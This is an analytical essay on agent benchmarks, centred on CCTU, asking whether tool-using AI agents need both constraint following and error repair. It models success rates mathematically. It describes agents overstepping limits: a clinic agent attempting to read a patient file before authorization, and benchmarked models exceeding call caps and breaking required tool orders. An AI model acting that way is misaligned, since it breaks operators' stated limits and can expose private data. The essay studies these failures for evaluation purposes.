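# Whether language-model agents need both instruction following and self-refinement

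## Tool-using agents, constraints and the two traits

A tool-using agent is a language model that repeatedly calls programs, such as a search engine, a database or a command line, and reads what they return until it gives a final answer. People use these agents for tasks like writing software or booking flights, and they usually attach conditions, such as a cap on the number of calls or a required order of steps. An agent can meet those conditions by keeping to them from the first step, which takes instruction following, or by noticing and correcting a violation, which takes self-refinement. It is not obvious that an agent needs both traits, because perfect reliability at either one might make the other mostly unnecessary.

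### The agent loop

A run begins when a surrounding program assembles a prompt, the text from which the model generates its next output. The prompt normally opens with general instructions from whoever built or operates the agent (the system prompt). The tool descriptions come next, giving each tool's name, purpose and accepted arguments, and the user's request follows them. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this arrangement for Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. Every item in a Codex prompt also has a role, and the roles have a fixed order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant.

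The model responds to this prompt with either a final message, which ends the run, or a tool call. After a tool call, the surrounding program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Each new prompt contains the entire previous one, so the original instructions remain, followed by a growing list of calls and results. According to Bolin, one request can lead to hundreds of calls.

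Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, put the loop into notation. At step *t* the model chooses an action *a*ₜ, which is either a tool with its arguments or Finish(*y*), where *y* is the final answer. A tool call has two effects. It returns feedback *f*ₜ (a table, a text, an error code), and it moves the environment into a new state. The trajectory is the full record of the run, every message, call and result in order:

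τ = ((*a*₀, *f*₀), (*a*₁, *f*₁), …, Finish(*y*))

An agent that makes a wrong tool call usually learns of the mistake from the feedback. By then the call has also changed the state, unless something stopped it.

### Constraints, validators and three runs

Suppose a clinic runs an agent that answers staff questions. The agent has one tool, `check_authorization`, that checks whether a staff member may see a given patient's file, and another, `read_record`, that returns the file. The system prompt allows at most three tool calls per request and forbids calling `read_record` until `check_authorization` has returned yes. A nurse asks for the date of patient 4471's last tetanus shot.

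Both limits are constraints, which are stated limits on how the agent may do the task or on how the answer must look. The clinic's two constraints apply to the whole of τ, which may contain at most three calls and no `read_record` without an earlier approval. A rule such as "reply in one sentence" would apply only to *y*. Conditions this precise suit a validator, a program that checks each step against the constraints and reports violations to the agent. The clinic's validator also blocks the offending call, which still counts towards the limit of three.

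| Run | First call | Second call | Third call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Check authorization: yes | Read record: file returned | None needed | Correct date |
| Repaired | Read record: blocked, no authorization | Check authorization: yes | Read record: file returned | Correct date |
| Failed | Read record: blocked, no authorization | Read record, patient number in a new format: blocked again | Check authorization: yes | No calls left, no date |

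The clean run and the repaired run give the nurse the same date, so only someone who reads the trajectories could tell them apart. In the failed run, the validator's message was correct, but the agent mistook it for a formatting error, spent a call on the formatting, and had none left after it finally ran the check. The cap of three calls leaves room for only one mistake, so the repaired run would have failed with a cap of two.

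Instruction following means keeping to the stated constraints at every step of the run, without correction. Self-refinement means changing behaviour after an error to correct it, with or without outside feedback. An agent breaks a constraint only when it issues the call, so a model that drafts a `read_record` call in its reasoning, drops it and checks authorization first is still following instructions.

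### What self-refinement can mean

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers use "self-correction" both for a model that only rereads its own answer and for one that gets help from a code interpreter or a search engine. For agents, three activities need separate names.

In unaided revision, the model rereads its answer with no new information, as when the clinic's agent rereads its draft reply to check the date. In repair on feedback, the agent receives a tool error or a validator message during the run and adjusts its next steps. In a retry, the agent restarts the task after a failed run, with at most a note about what went wrong.

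Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built a well-known version of the retry in *Reflexion*. After a failed attempt, their agent writes down a short lesson, and its next attempt begins with the last three lessons in the prompt. On AlfWorld, a set of text-only household tasks such as finding a spatula or chilling a tomato, it completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. But the experimenters reset the environment between trials, which a clinic can't do once the wrong person has read a file, so the result is little evidence of whether an agent can rescue a run that is going wrong. The failed runs of the agent without lessons are more informative about that. It often acted as if it held an object that it had never picked up, and it could not trace its way back to the mistake.

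Repair on feedback happens inside the run, under the same constraints as the original error, and gives the agent new information. It works only if the feedback reaches the model, which designers cannot take for granted. The Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, an accepted change to a standard for connecting models to tools, addresses errors that the surrounding software caught but never passed on to the model. Its example is a flight-booking tool that rejects departure dates in the past. Without the reason for the rejection, the model sends the same date again; in the code editor Cursor, it typically made the identical request three times. Someone who saw only those runs could easily have concluded that the model was bad at repair. Under the revised rule, the model receives the error message.

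### Two separate lines of research

Early tests of instruction following evaluated single answers. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. GPT-4 satisfied every instruction in 76.9 per cent of the prompts, and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 did so in 43.1 per cent. The models had no tools and answered each prompt once. IFEval therefore tests constraints on *y*, with no earlier steps in the trajectory where a model could make or correct a mistake.

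In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write a draft, then criticise and rewrite it for up to four rounds. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6 per cent, but its score in school mathematics barely moved, from 92.9 to 93.1. The weak point in mathematics was the criticism, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94 per cent of the answers was that everything looked good. Gains in mathematics grew to 5 points or more when an outside source flagged the wrong answers.

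Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that unaided revision could lower accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round of review and 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after a single round. Both models improved when the experimenters used the known correct answers to decide when to stop the revision, so the models could produce better answers but could not identify which of their answers needed replacing.

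One of the smaller experiments by Huang and colleagues comes close to comparing the two traits directly. Madaan and colleagues had asked models to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and their self-refinement loop raised the share of concepts that appeared. However, their opening prompt never clearly stated that the text had to include every concept; only the feedback introduced that requirement. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-3.5. With the original prompt, the loop raised coverage from 53.0 to 61.1 per cent, using seven model calls. With one added sentence asking for all the concepts, a single call reached 81.8 per cent, and running the loop after that lowered coverage to 75.1 per cent. Stating the constraint at the start therefore produced higher coverage than a loop that supplied it late. I would call this a substitution of one trait for the other only in a loose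 sense, because the wording of the instruction improved while the model's ability to follow it stayed the same.

Kamoi and colleagues later applied this lesson to experimental design, arguing that any experiment meant to show that a model can correct itself must start from the best first answer the model can give.

Later work has narrowed the pessimistic finding of 2023. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five newer models satisfiability puzzles, in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Unaided revision removed 65.66 per cent of the errors on average and spoiled a correct answer in at most 2.1 per cent of cases. On two broad reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the latter figure reached 13.25 per cent. The difference is probably because a satisfiability answer is easy to check against the formula.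 Many agent constraints are just as easy to check. For example, an agent could in principle catch a breach of the clinic's cap by counting to three, without any validator.

How much a second look is worth also depends on how good the first one was. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers that revision repairs) from the harm rate (the share of right answers that it spoils). If *A* is the accuracy before revision, then

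change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × recovery rate − *A* × harm rate

Two of Zhang's cases have the same recovery rate, 35.0 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4 per cent on school mathematics and gained 25.5 points, even though it turned 19.1 per cent of its right answers wrong. Llama-3.1-70B started at about 89 per cent on a reading test and turned only 5.4 per cent of its right answers wrong, but it lost 1.1 points because it started with many more right answers.

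Models improve their answers much more when they receive feedback. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) marked answers to 1,000 problems against checklists and let models revise over five turns. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points. Given a list of the checklist items its answers had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points to reach 98.4 per cent, though the small Llama-3.1-8B gained only 28.7. These lists came straight from the marking scheme, so the test measures how well a model acts on a perfect diagnosis, which an error code from a real tool seldom provides.

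### The question

None of these experiments can settle whether an agent needs both traits. IFEval gave models no chance to repair their answers, and the revision studies mostly scored answers, with no limits on how the model reached them. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures both traits in the same runs. This lets researchers ask whether more of one trait can make up for less of the other when the task and the agent's skill with tools are held fixed.

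The task has to stay fixed because tasks differ in how many errors an agent can make and still succeed, as the clinic's cap of three calls and the stricter cap of two showed. Competence has to stay fixed because an agent can fail even if it has both traits. Suppose it checks authorization and then reads the file, in the right order, but does so for the wrong patient, 4417. It has broken no constraint and receives no error message, but the date is wrong. Comparing a model that often makes such mistakes with one that seldom does would reveal little about either trait.

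The answer also depends on who judges the run. A clinic manager who wants the correct date will accept the repaired run, but an auditor who wants the agent never to attempt an unauthorized read will reject it, however quickly the agent recovered.

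## The CCTU benchmark and its two ways of succeeding

CCTU scores every run by both standards. It records whether the agent solved the task without any violations, as the auditor would want, and whether it solved the task and corrected any violations, which is enough for the manager. When Ye and colleagues published the benchmark in March 2026, one model led on the first score and another led on the second. They concluded that instruction following and self-refinement are both essential. The results show two ways of succeeding, but they are much weaker evidence that an agent needs both traits.

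### Tasks, constraints and the validator

The 200 tasks are questions that the agent must answer by calling tools. The questions and tools come from FTRL, a collection of training and test environments introduced in *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). CCTU has 50 questions of each of four kinds. A single-hop question needs one lookup. A parallel single-hop question needs several lookups that do not depend on each other, such as the power ratings of two cookers. A multi-hop question needs a series of lookups, each using the result of the previous one. A parallel multi-hop question combines both patterns.

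Tasks come with about nine tools on average, some of which the agent does not need. Each tool is a small program with the right answer built in, which it returns only for valid arguments. This makes the questions hard even without constraints. In the 2025 tests, Claude 4.0 Sonnet had the highest completeness score of the commercial models, at 56.07 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 42.01 per cent.

Ye and colleagues then added constraints. They distinguish 12 types in four dimensions, and the consequences of a violation depend on the type.

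| Dimension | What the constraint limits | If the agent breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Number of rounds | The run ends |
| Resource | Total number of tool calls | Extra calls have no effect |
| Resource | Calls to a particular tool | That tool becomes unavailable |
| Behaviour | Order of tools | The validator rejects the call and names the tool that must come first |
| Behaviour | Tools that must run in the same step | The validator rejects the call and names the missing partner |
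| Behaviour | Number of calls in one step | Extra calls have no effect; with too few, the agent cannot finish |
| Toolset | Which tools and arguments exist | The call fails |
| Toolset | Which arguments are compulsory | The call fails |
| Toolset | The type of each argument | The call fails |
| Response | Length of the answer | The agent must write the answer again |
| Response | Format of the answer | The agent must write the answer again |
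| Response | Content of the answer | The agent must write the answer again |

A task has between four and 12 of these types, and seven on average. The instructions and tool descriptions together average 4,754 tokens (words or pieces of words), and each constraint normally appears in only one place.

Automatically added constraints can easily make a task impossible. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-32B, solve each task first, then added only constraints that its solution would satisfy. Graduate students checked the results and revised 44 tasks and 54 validators. One task asked for the combined wattage of an induction cooktop and a range, which takes two lookups, but its constraint allowed only one call. The students raised the cap to two, which made the task solvable but left no spare call for an agent that gets the first lookup wrong. Qwen3-32B also had the advantage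 of seeing the tools' code when it solved the tasks, so some caps may be tighter for the tested agents than they look.

Like the clinic's validator, CCTU's blocks calls that violate a constraint, but it also checks the final answer. Its messages describe the specific violation, such as calling a tool twice when the limit is once.

### An example task

In one task, the agent must work out which is older, the telephone or a monument identified only by a chain of clues. The monument stands in a province governed by a politician who started reforms inspired by a movement that came from the region where a philosopher famous for his allegory was born. The agent has 13 tools. In the expected solution, the first tool returns Plato and the second returns his birthplace, Athens. Further calls lead to democracy, Benjamin Franklin, Pennsylvania and the Liberty Bell. The last two calls return 1752 for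 the bell and 1876 for the telephone, so the bell is older.

A model might well guess the answer from memory, but the prompt forbids that, and the task counts as solved only if the agent has obtained every intermediate result from a tool. The prompt also contains four other constraints:

- The agent has at most 20 rounds, where a round is one output of the model.
- It may call the tool that identifies philosophers only once.
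- It must call that tool before the one that looks up historical figures.
- Its final answer must end with a full stop.

With the three toolset types, this task has seven types of constraint, exactly the average.

Suppose the agent already knows that the allegory is Plato's and looks up his birthplace immediately. The validator rejects the call and indicates which tool has to come first. The agent can still call the two tools in the right order and finish the task, but it can no longer achieve a clean success. A more serious mistake would be to call the philosopher tool with a badly chosen description and get nothing back. This breaks no constraint, but it uses up the agent's only call to that tool, so the agent probably can't solve the task any more.

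### The two scores

CCTU turns this distinction into two numbers. Task *i* has a set of sub-questions *q*ᵢⱼ, each of which ends up solved or unsolved, and a set of constraints *c*ᵢₖ. A constraint is satisfied if the agent never broke it, soft-satisfied if the agent broke it and then put the violation right, and unsatisfied otherwise. For *N* tasks,

PSR = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**[every *q*ᵢⱼ is solved, and every *c*ᵢₖ is satisfied]

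SR = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**[every *q*ᵢⱼ is solved, and every *c*ᵢₖ is satisfied or soft-satisfied]

where **1**[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. PSR, the perfect solve rate, is the share of tasks that end in clean success. SR, the solve rate, is the share that end in eventual success. Every clean success counts towards both, so SR − PSR is the share of tasks that the agent solved after repairing at least one violation.

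### Results for nine models

Ye and colleagues ran nine models three times each, with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it acts. These are the results with thinking, in per cent:

| Model | Developer | PSR | SR | SR − PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 18.17 | 24.50 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 16.50 | 22.83 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 14.83 | 34.17 | 19.3 |
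| Seed-2.0-Pro | ByteDance | 14.83 | 20.33 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Alibaba | 10.67 | 24.83 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 10.50 | 19.33 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 9.00 | 18.00 | 9.0 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 8.17 | 11.83 | 3.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 7.67 | 21.33 | 13.7 |

All nine models are now several releases old, and nobody appears to have published CCTU scores for their successors, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. The differences between the models are still useful because they show how a run can succeed.

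GPT-5.2 has the highest PSR and Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest SR. More than half of Opus 4.6's successes came after it repaired a violation, compared with only about a quarter of GPT-5.2's. According to Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.2 breaks fewer constraints but struggles to recover from violations, while Opus 4.6 breaks more but makes up for it with repairs.

Two other pairs in the table show this more clearly because one score in each pair is equal or nearly equal. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus have almost the same SR, but Qwen3.5-Plus has far fewer clean successes and reaches that SR through repair. Opus 4.6 and Seed-2.0-Pro have the same PSR, but Opus 4.6 is nearly 14 points ahead on SR.

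Every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.83 per cent. Of the resource constraints, models had the most trouble with the cap on total tool calls, perhaps because training rewards them for succeeding by trial and error. In their final answers, models tended to summarise the tool results and leave out required elements.

The models also differed widely in how many of their errors they corrected. Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36 per cent, no other model reached 60 per cent, and o3 corrected only 18.57 per cent. The models corrected toolset errors, such as a missing argument, more often than violations of the behaviour and response constraints.

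However, a high correction rate did not guarantee a high score. With thinking switched on, DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected 52.77 per cent of its errors, yet its SR was only 18.00. It made more errors, and Ye and colleagues also describe it as weaker at using tools.

### How much 200 tasks can show

The argument for two distinct strategies relies heavily on GPT-5.2's lead in PSR, which is 3.3 points. Whether a lead of that size means anything depends on the standard error, which measures how far a score would typically move if the benchmark's builders had drawn a different set of tasks of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a score *p* on *n* tasks that the model either passes or fails:

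standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 200 tasks, this gives a standard error of 2.7 points for GPT-5.2's PSR and 2.5 for Opus 4.6's. The standard error of the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.7 points, which is larger than the 3.3-point lead. By convention, a difference has to exceed 1.96 times its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Opus 4.6's 9.7-point lead in SR, with a standard error of 4.5, just exceeds that threshold.

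These estimates are rough and somewhat too cautious. They treat each score as if it came from a single run, and the two models as if they had faced different tasks. Both models faced the same 200 tasks, and models tend to fail on the same ones, so some of the sampling error cancels out in a task-by-task comparison. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models this way and found that, with one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is often close to that of a single model's score. For CCTU this would be about 2.6 points for PSR and 3.2 for SR. Opus 4.6's lead in SR then looks statistically significant, while GPT-5.2's lead in PSR still falls short of the threshold of about 5 points. Averaging over three runs would lower both standard errors further, so the PSR lead may well be real, but the published averages don't establish it.

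Readers of the original results could easily come away with more confidence than this. Ye and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.03 points for both PSR scores, which makes a gap of 3.3 look comfortable. But that deviation describes how much a model's score varied between its three runs on the same 200 tasks. Miller separates the two sources of variation:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance between runs/*K*)/*n*

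Here *K* is the number of runs per task, and increasing it shrinks only the second term. Wang illustrates the problem with two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions and never change their answers between runs. One gets 50 right and the other 52. This doesn't show that the second model is better, because another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a more recent benchmark for software-writing agents, therefore reports both kinds of interval and uses the one based on tasks as its headline figure.

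Ye and colleagues acknowledge that 200 tasks is a small number, but argue that with seven types of constraint per task, the benchmark tests more than that number suggests. The constraints do add variety, but they do little to make PSR and SR more precise, since each task still contributes one success or failure per run. Scoring every constraint separately would help less than the number of constraints implies, because results from the same task tend to be correlated. Miller shows that on a reading test with several questions per passage, treating the questions as independent made the standard error about three times too small.

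### Where the PSR lead comes from

With thinking switched off, GPT-5.2's lead on PSR almost disappears (16.00 against 15.50 for Opus 4.6), while Opus 4.6 stays far ahead on SR (34.50 against 20.33). There is little sign of a trade-off between the two scores in this mode.

The results with thinking also look different once they are split by type of question:

| Type of question | GPT-5.2, PSR | Opus 4.6, PSR | GPT-5.2, SR | Opus 4.6, SR |
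|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 24.67 | 10.00 | 32.67 | 34.67 |
| Parallel single-hop | 17.33 | 13.33 | 24.67 | 30.67 |
| Multi-hop | 20.67 | 23.33 | 25.33 | 38.67 |
| Parallel multi-hop | 10.00 | 12.67 | 15.33 | 32.67 |

GPT-5.2 has the higher PSR in the two single-hop groups, but Opus 4.6 leads on both PSR and SR in the two multi-hop groups. Most of GPT-5.2's overall PSR lead comes from the 50 questions that need just one lookup. Without them, Opus 4.6 would be marginally ahead, at 16.4 to 16.0.

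Oddly, Opus 4.6 has its lowest PSR on the simplest questions. This may be because questions with one lookup often have a very low cap on calls, which a single exploratory call would exceed. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus show a similar pattern, with PSRs of about 5 per cent on single-hop questions and SRs above 20. This is still guesswork, because each group has only 50 questions. The largest of the four PSR gaps in the table, 14.7 points on single-hop questions, has a standard error of 7.4 by the rough method.

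### Tool skill and the thinking-mode cases

Neither score isolates the trait that it seems to measure. A clean success requires the agent to keep to the constraints and also to solve the task:

PSR = share of runs without a violation × share of those runs that solve the task

The second factor can be quite low. DeepSeek-V3.2 avoided violations in 13.17 per cent of cases, but its PSR was 9.00 with thinking and 6.50 without, so between a third and a half of its violation-free runs failed for some other reason. This factor could also affect the comparison at the top of the table. If Opus 4.6 is better at finding the right arguments and GPT-5.2 is better at keeping to constraints, their PSRs could be similar even though they differ more in instruction following than the scores suggest. SR also depends on more than instruction following, and Ye and colleagues attribute Opus 4.6's high SR partly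 to its skill with tools.

Three cases that they describe in detail show how much this skill can matter. They chose the cases to explain why thinking did not help every model. It raised Seed-2.0-Pro's PSR from 10.00 to 14.83, but Kimi K2.5's fell from 10.67 to 7.67 and Opus 4.6's fell slightly, from 15.50 to 14.83. (Opus 4.6's decline amounts to four runs out of 600, which hardly needs an explanation.)

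In the first case, Opus 4.6 had to find out what type of vehicles the European Parliament had voted to ban from sale from 2035. In both modes, its first search left out the vehicle type and returned nothing. Without thinking, it added "combustion engine", kept everything else and got the answer. With thinking, it made the same addition but also wrongly changed the subject of the search from "vehicle sales" to "emissions". Later it restored the subject but wrongly changed the type of action from "ban" to "approval". Ye and colleagues call this overthinking, and changing several things at once is a poor way to find a fault. But the task is strange, because the agent had to find the vehicle type with a tool that returned a result only if the search already included it.

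Kimi K2.5's case has a similar flaw. The question was where Palestinians and Israeli police had clashed on 5 April 2023. With thinking off, the model searched for "Israel", found nothing, and then found the answer under "Palestine". With thinking on, it tried "Jerusalem" and then "West Bank", and ran out of calls. The answer was the Al-Aqsa Mosque, which is in Jerusalem, so "Jerusalem" was a sensible first guess that the tool happened not to accept.

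Only the third case is about repairing a violation. Seed-2.0-Pro had to call a tool for finding academic papers in the same step as another suitable tool, such as one for identifying countries. With thinking turned off, it first called the paper tool alone, read the error message and then called the paper and country tools together. With thinking on, it first paired the paper tool with an unsuitable one. The error message was clear enough to follow, but the model reasoned that it had already used the country tool earlier in the run, so it called the paper tool alone and received the same error again.

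In the first two cases, the agent broke no constraint when its search returned nothing. It needed to guess well which arguments the tool would accept. A model that is good at such guesses will score higher on both PSR and SR, regardless of how well it follows instructions or refines its own work. Testing the same nine models on the same questions without constraints would show how large this effect is.

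### Are both traits essential?

Even a large and certain difference between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 would not show that an agent needs both traits. Repair does not count towards PSR, so an agent that solved every task without breaking a constraint would score 100 per cent on both measures even if it could not repair violations. An agent that broke a constraint in every run could still reach an SR of 100 per cent, with a PSR of zero, if it repaired all the damage and no violation ended the run. No model in the table is close to either extreme. At the models' actual skill levels, both traits helped, and for eventual success a model could partly make up for weakness in one with strength in the other, as Qwen3.5-Plus did.

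Two features of the benchmark make repair easier. The validator blocks a violating call before the tool runs, and the agent gets an exact description of what it did wrong. A violation therefore usually uses up only a round or a call. Even if a call went through, there would be little to undo, because the tools in the published examples only look things up. An agent that emails the wrong person has neither advantage. SR in CCTU shows what repair can achieve when most errors have minor consequences, but it provides little evidence about errors that nobody can undo.

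The other feature is the wording of the prompt. In the example task, the system prompt requires the agent to keep retrying after a failed call until it completes the sub-task, and the user's message repeats the demand. The same system prompt allows only one call to the philosopher tool. The agent can follow both instructions, because the prompt also suggests trying a different tool, but if that one call fails, the demand to retry encourages a second call that the cap forbids. An agent that prioritizes persistence will make the second call and lose its clean success, while one that prioritizes the cap may stop short of an answer. How models settle this conflict could explain some of the difference between one with a high SR and one with a high PSR. If so, a clearer prompt would change the scores without changing the models' ability to follow instructions or repair errors.

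## A calculation of how far one trait can make up for the other

A short calculation shows how much an agent gains from more of either trait when it is perfect at neither.

### The formula

Suppose a run has *n* points at which the agent could break a constraint. At each point it does so with chance *v*, and it then repairs the violation with chance *r*. Better instruction following lowers *v*, and better self-refinement raises *r*. A point ends badly only if the agent breaks the constraint and fails to repair it, which has a chance of *v*(1 − *r*), the residual. If the points are independent, their chances multiply. With *s* as the chance that the agent can solve the task at all,

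clean success = *s* × (1 − *v*)ⁿ

eventual success = *s* × (1 − *v*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

These correspond to CCTU's PSR and SR. The examples below use *n* = 20 and *s* = 1. A lower *s* would reduce both results by the same factor.

| Agent | *v* | *r* | Residual | Clean success | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.035 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.035 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

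Agent A breaks constraints twice as often as agent B but is much better at repairs (its *r* is about the same as Opus 4.6's correction rate in CCTU). The better repairs fully make up for the extra violations in eventual success, but they don't improve clean success, because *r* does not appear in that formula. A quarter of A's successes are clean, compared with almost three quarters of B's. Command-line coding agents look more like A. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of their successful runs recovered from at least one error, although that count includes errors other than broken constraints.

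The same arithmetic shows how long a run each agent can manage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) as the number of steps at which an agent with accuracy *p* per step, and no ability to correct itself, still has a 50 per cent chance of success. For clean success, *p* is 1 − *v*, so A's chance stays above one half for 6 points and B's for 13. For eventual success, *p* is 1 minus the residual, and both agents' chances stay above one half for 19 points.

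To reach 90 per cent eventual success over 20 points, A would need an *r* of about 0.95 and B about 0.90. Over 100 points, both would need about 0.98 or more. To reach 90 per cent clean success over 20 points, an agent needs a *v* of about 0.005, however good its repairs are.

### Why each trait is worth less when the other is strong

Eventual success depends only on the product of *v* and 1 − *r*, so halving the violation rate has the same effect as halving the share of violations left unrepaired. The benefits of the two traits also overlap. If an agent repairs nine violations in ten, it would have repaired nine in ten of the violations that better instruction following would prevent. Likewise, better repair does little for an agent that rarely commits violations.

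This is what an agent gains by halving *v* from 0.10 to 0.05:

| *r* | Eventual success before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 24 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 24 |
| 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 21 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5 |

The residual always falls by less when *r* is higher, but the gain in success rises slightly until *r* is about 0.3 and then shrinks. An agent that repairs little fails most of its runs, and preventing one violation often doesn't save a run that contains another. The traits therefore make up for each other most clearly in agents that already succeed most of the time.

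### Errors that the agent misses or cannot undo

So far the agent has noticed every violation and could have undone any of them. Now let *q* be the share of errors that are irreversible and *d* the chance that the agent notices an error. A repair then needs a reversible error, an agent that notices it and a successful fix, so the residual becomes

*v*(1 − (1 − *q*)*dr*)

| Case | A | B | A with *r* = 1 |
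|---|---|---|---|
| All errors noticed and reversible | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| One error in five irreversible (*q* = 0.2, *d* = 1) | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Half of errors unnoticed (*q* = 0, *d* = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Both (*q* = 0.2, *d* = 0.5) | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

B pulls ahead because it relies less on repair. The last column shows how much A could gain from better repair. If one error in five is irreversible, A would overtake B by fixing all the others, but it would still fail a third of its runs. If half the errors go unnoticed, A would do worse than B even if it fixed every error it noticed, although B's repair rate is only 0.30.

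CCTU is close to the first row because its validator reports each violation and blocks the offending calls. Outside such a benchmark, *q* can be far from zero. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) selected 129 agent errors, of which 15 were provably impossible to fix and another 57 had no known fix.

Experimenters can separate *d* from *r* by telling a model which of its answers are wrong. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), this raised accuracy on four-choice questions, compared with unaided reflection, by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 points for GPT-4o, the largest gain. Perfect detection helped little when the models couldn't then find the right answer. For agents, *d* should also cover more than whether an error is visible, because *Failure as a Process* found that recovery depended more on whether the agent acted on an error than on whether the error was observable.

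### Repairs under a call limit

Repairs also cost calls, and CCTU disregards any call beyond the cap. Suppose a task needs 20 calls, the cap leaves *k* to spare, and each repair costs exactly one. The agent then succeeds if it has at most *k* violations and repairs them all. Adding up the chances of 0, 1, 2, … *k* repaired violations gives

eventual success = Σⱼ C(*n*, *j*) (*vr*)ʲ (1 − *v*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for *j* from 0 to *k*

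where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* points out of *n*.

| Spare calls | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| No limit | 0.49 | 0.49 |

With no spare calls, eventual success is the same as clean success, and repair skill makes no difference. B gets nearly all the benefit of its repairs from a single spare call, while A needs three or more. So even a manager who cares only about the result should still prefer B when the cap on calls is tight.

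A generous cap has the opposite effect. If B's 0.30 is its chance of success per attempt, and attempts are independent, three attempts would fix 1 − 0.7³ = 66 per cent of its violations, about the same as A. So *r* depends on both the agent and its budget.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula treats *v* and *r* as constants and each point as independent of the others, which is a common starting point. *RoboVerify* (2026), a method for checking a robot's actions before it carries them out, makes the same assumption about rounds of recovery and cites evidence that software agents have a constant failure rate per unit of task length. But errors seem to make further errors more likely.

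Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of an error-free run fell below one half within 15 turns. When they planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed stable even when every earlier total was wrong. A constant *v* is therefore more plausible for models that reason before each step, at least on simple arithmetic.

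For tool use, the evidence is mostly observational. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collects several such findings. In one, a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to stray from the usual path if the previous call had strayed. Even a strong model may be vulnerable to earlier errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how well models solved problems with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation. The rank correlation between the two was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1's success without earlier mistakes was a poor predictor of its success with them.

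Dependence of this kind hurts an agent that relies on repair. Suppose the first violation doubles the chance of a violation at every later point, while *r* stays the same. A's eventual success then falls from 0.49 to 0.37, while B's falls only to 0.45. Making one error in five irreversible does almost the same damage.

The two traits may also be linked. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. A's average repair rate would still be 0.65 if it repaired 95 per cent of an easy half of its violations and 35 per cent of a hard half. If training then removed only the easy violations, *v* would halve to 0.05, but *r* would drop to 0.35. Eventual success would rise by less than 3 points, instead of the 21 in the earlier table, so the formula would greatly overstate the benefit of better instruction following.

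Recovery also depends on the task. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on repairing their own programs across four benchmarks, and found that the task overwhelmingly determined recovery, so an average rate can mislead. If half the tasks have a residual of 0.07 and the other half have none, the average is 0.035, the same as for A and B, but eventual success is 0.62.

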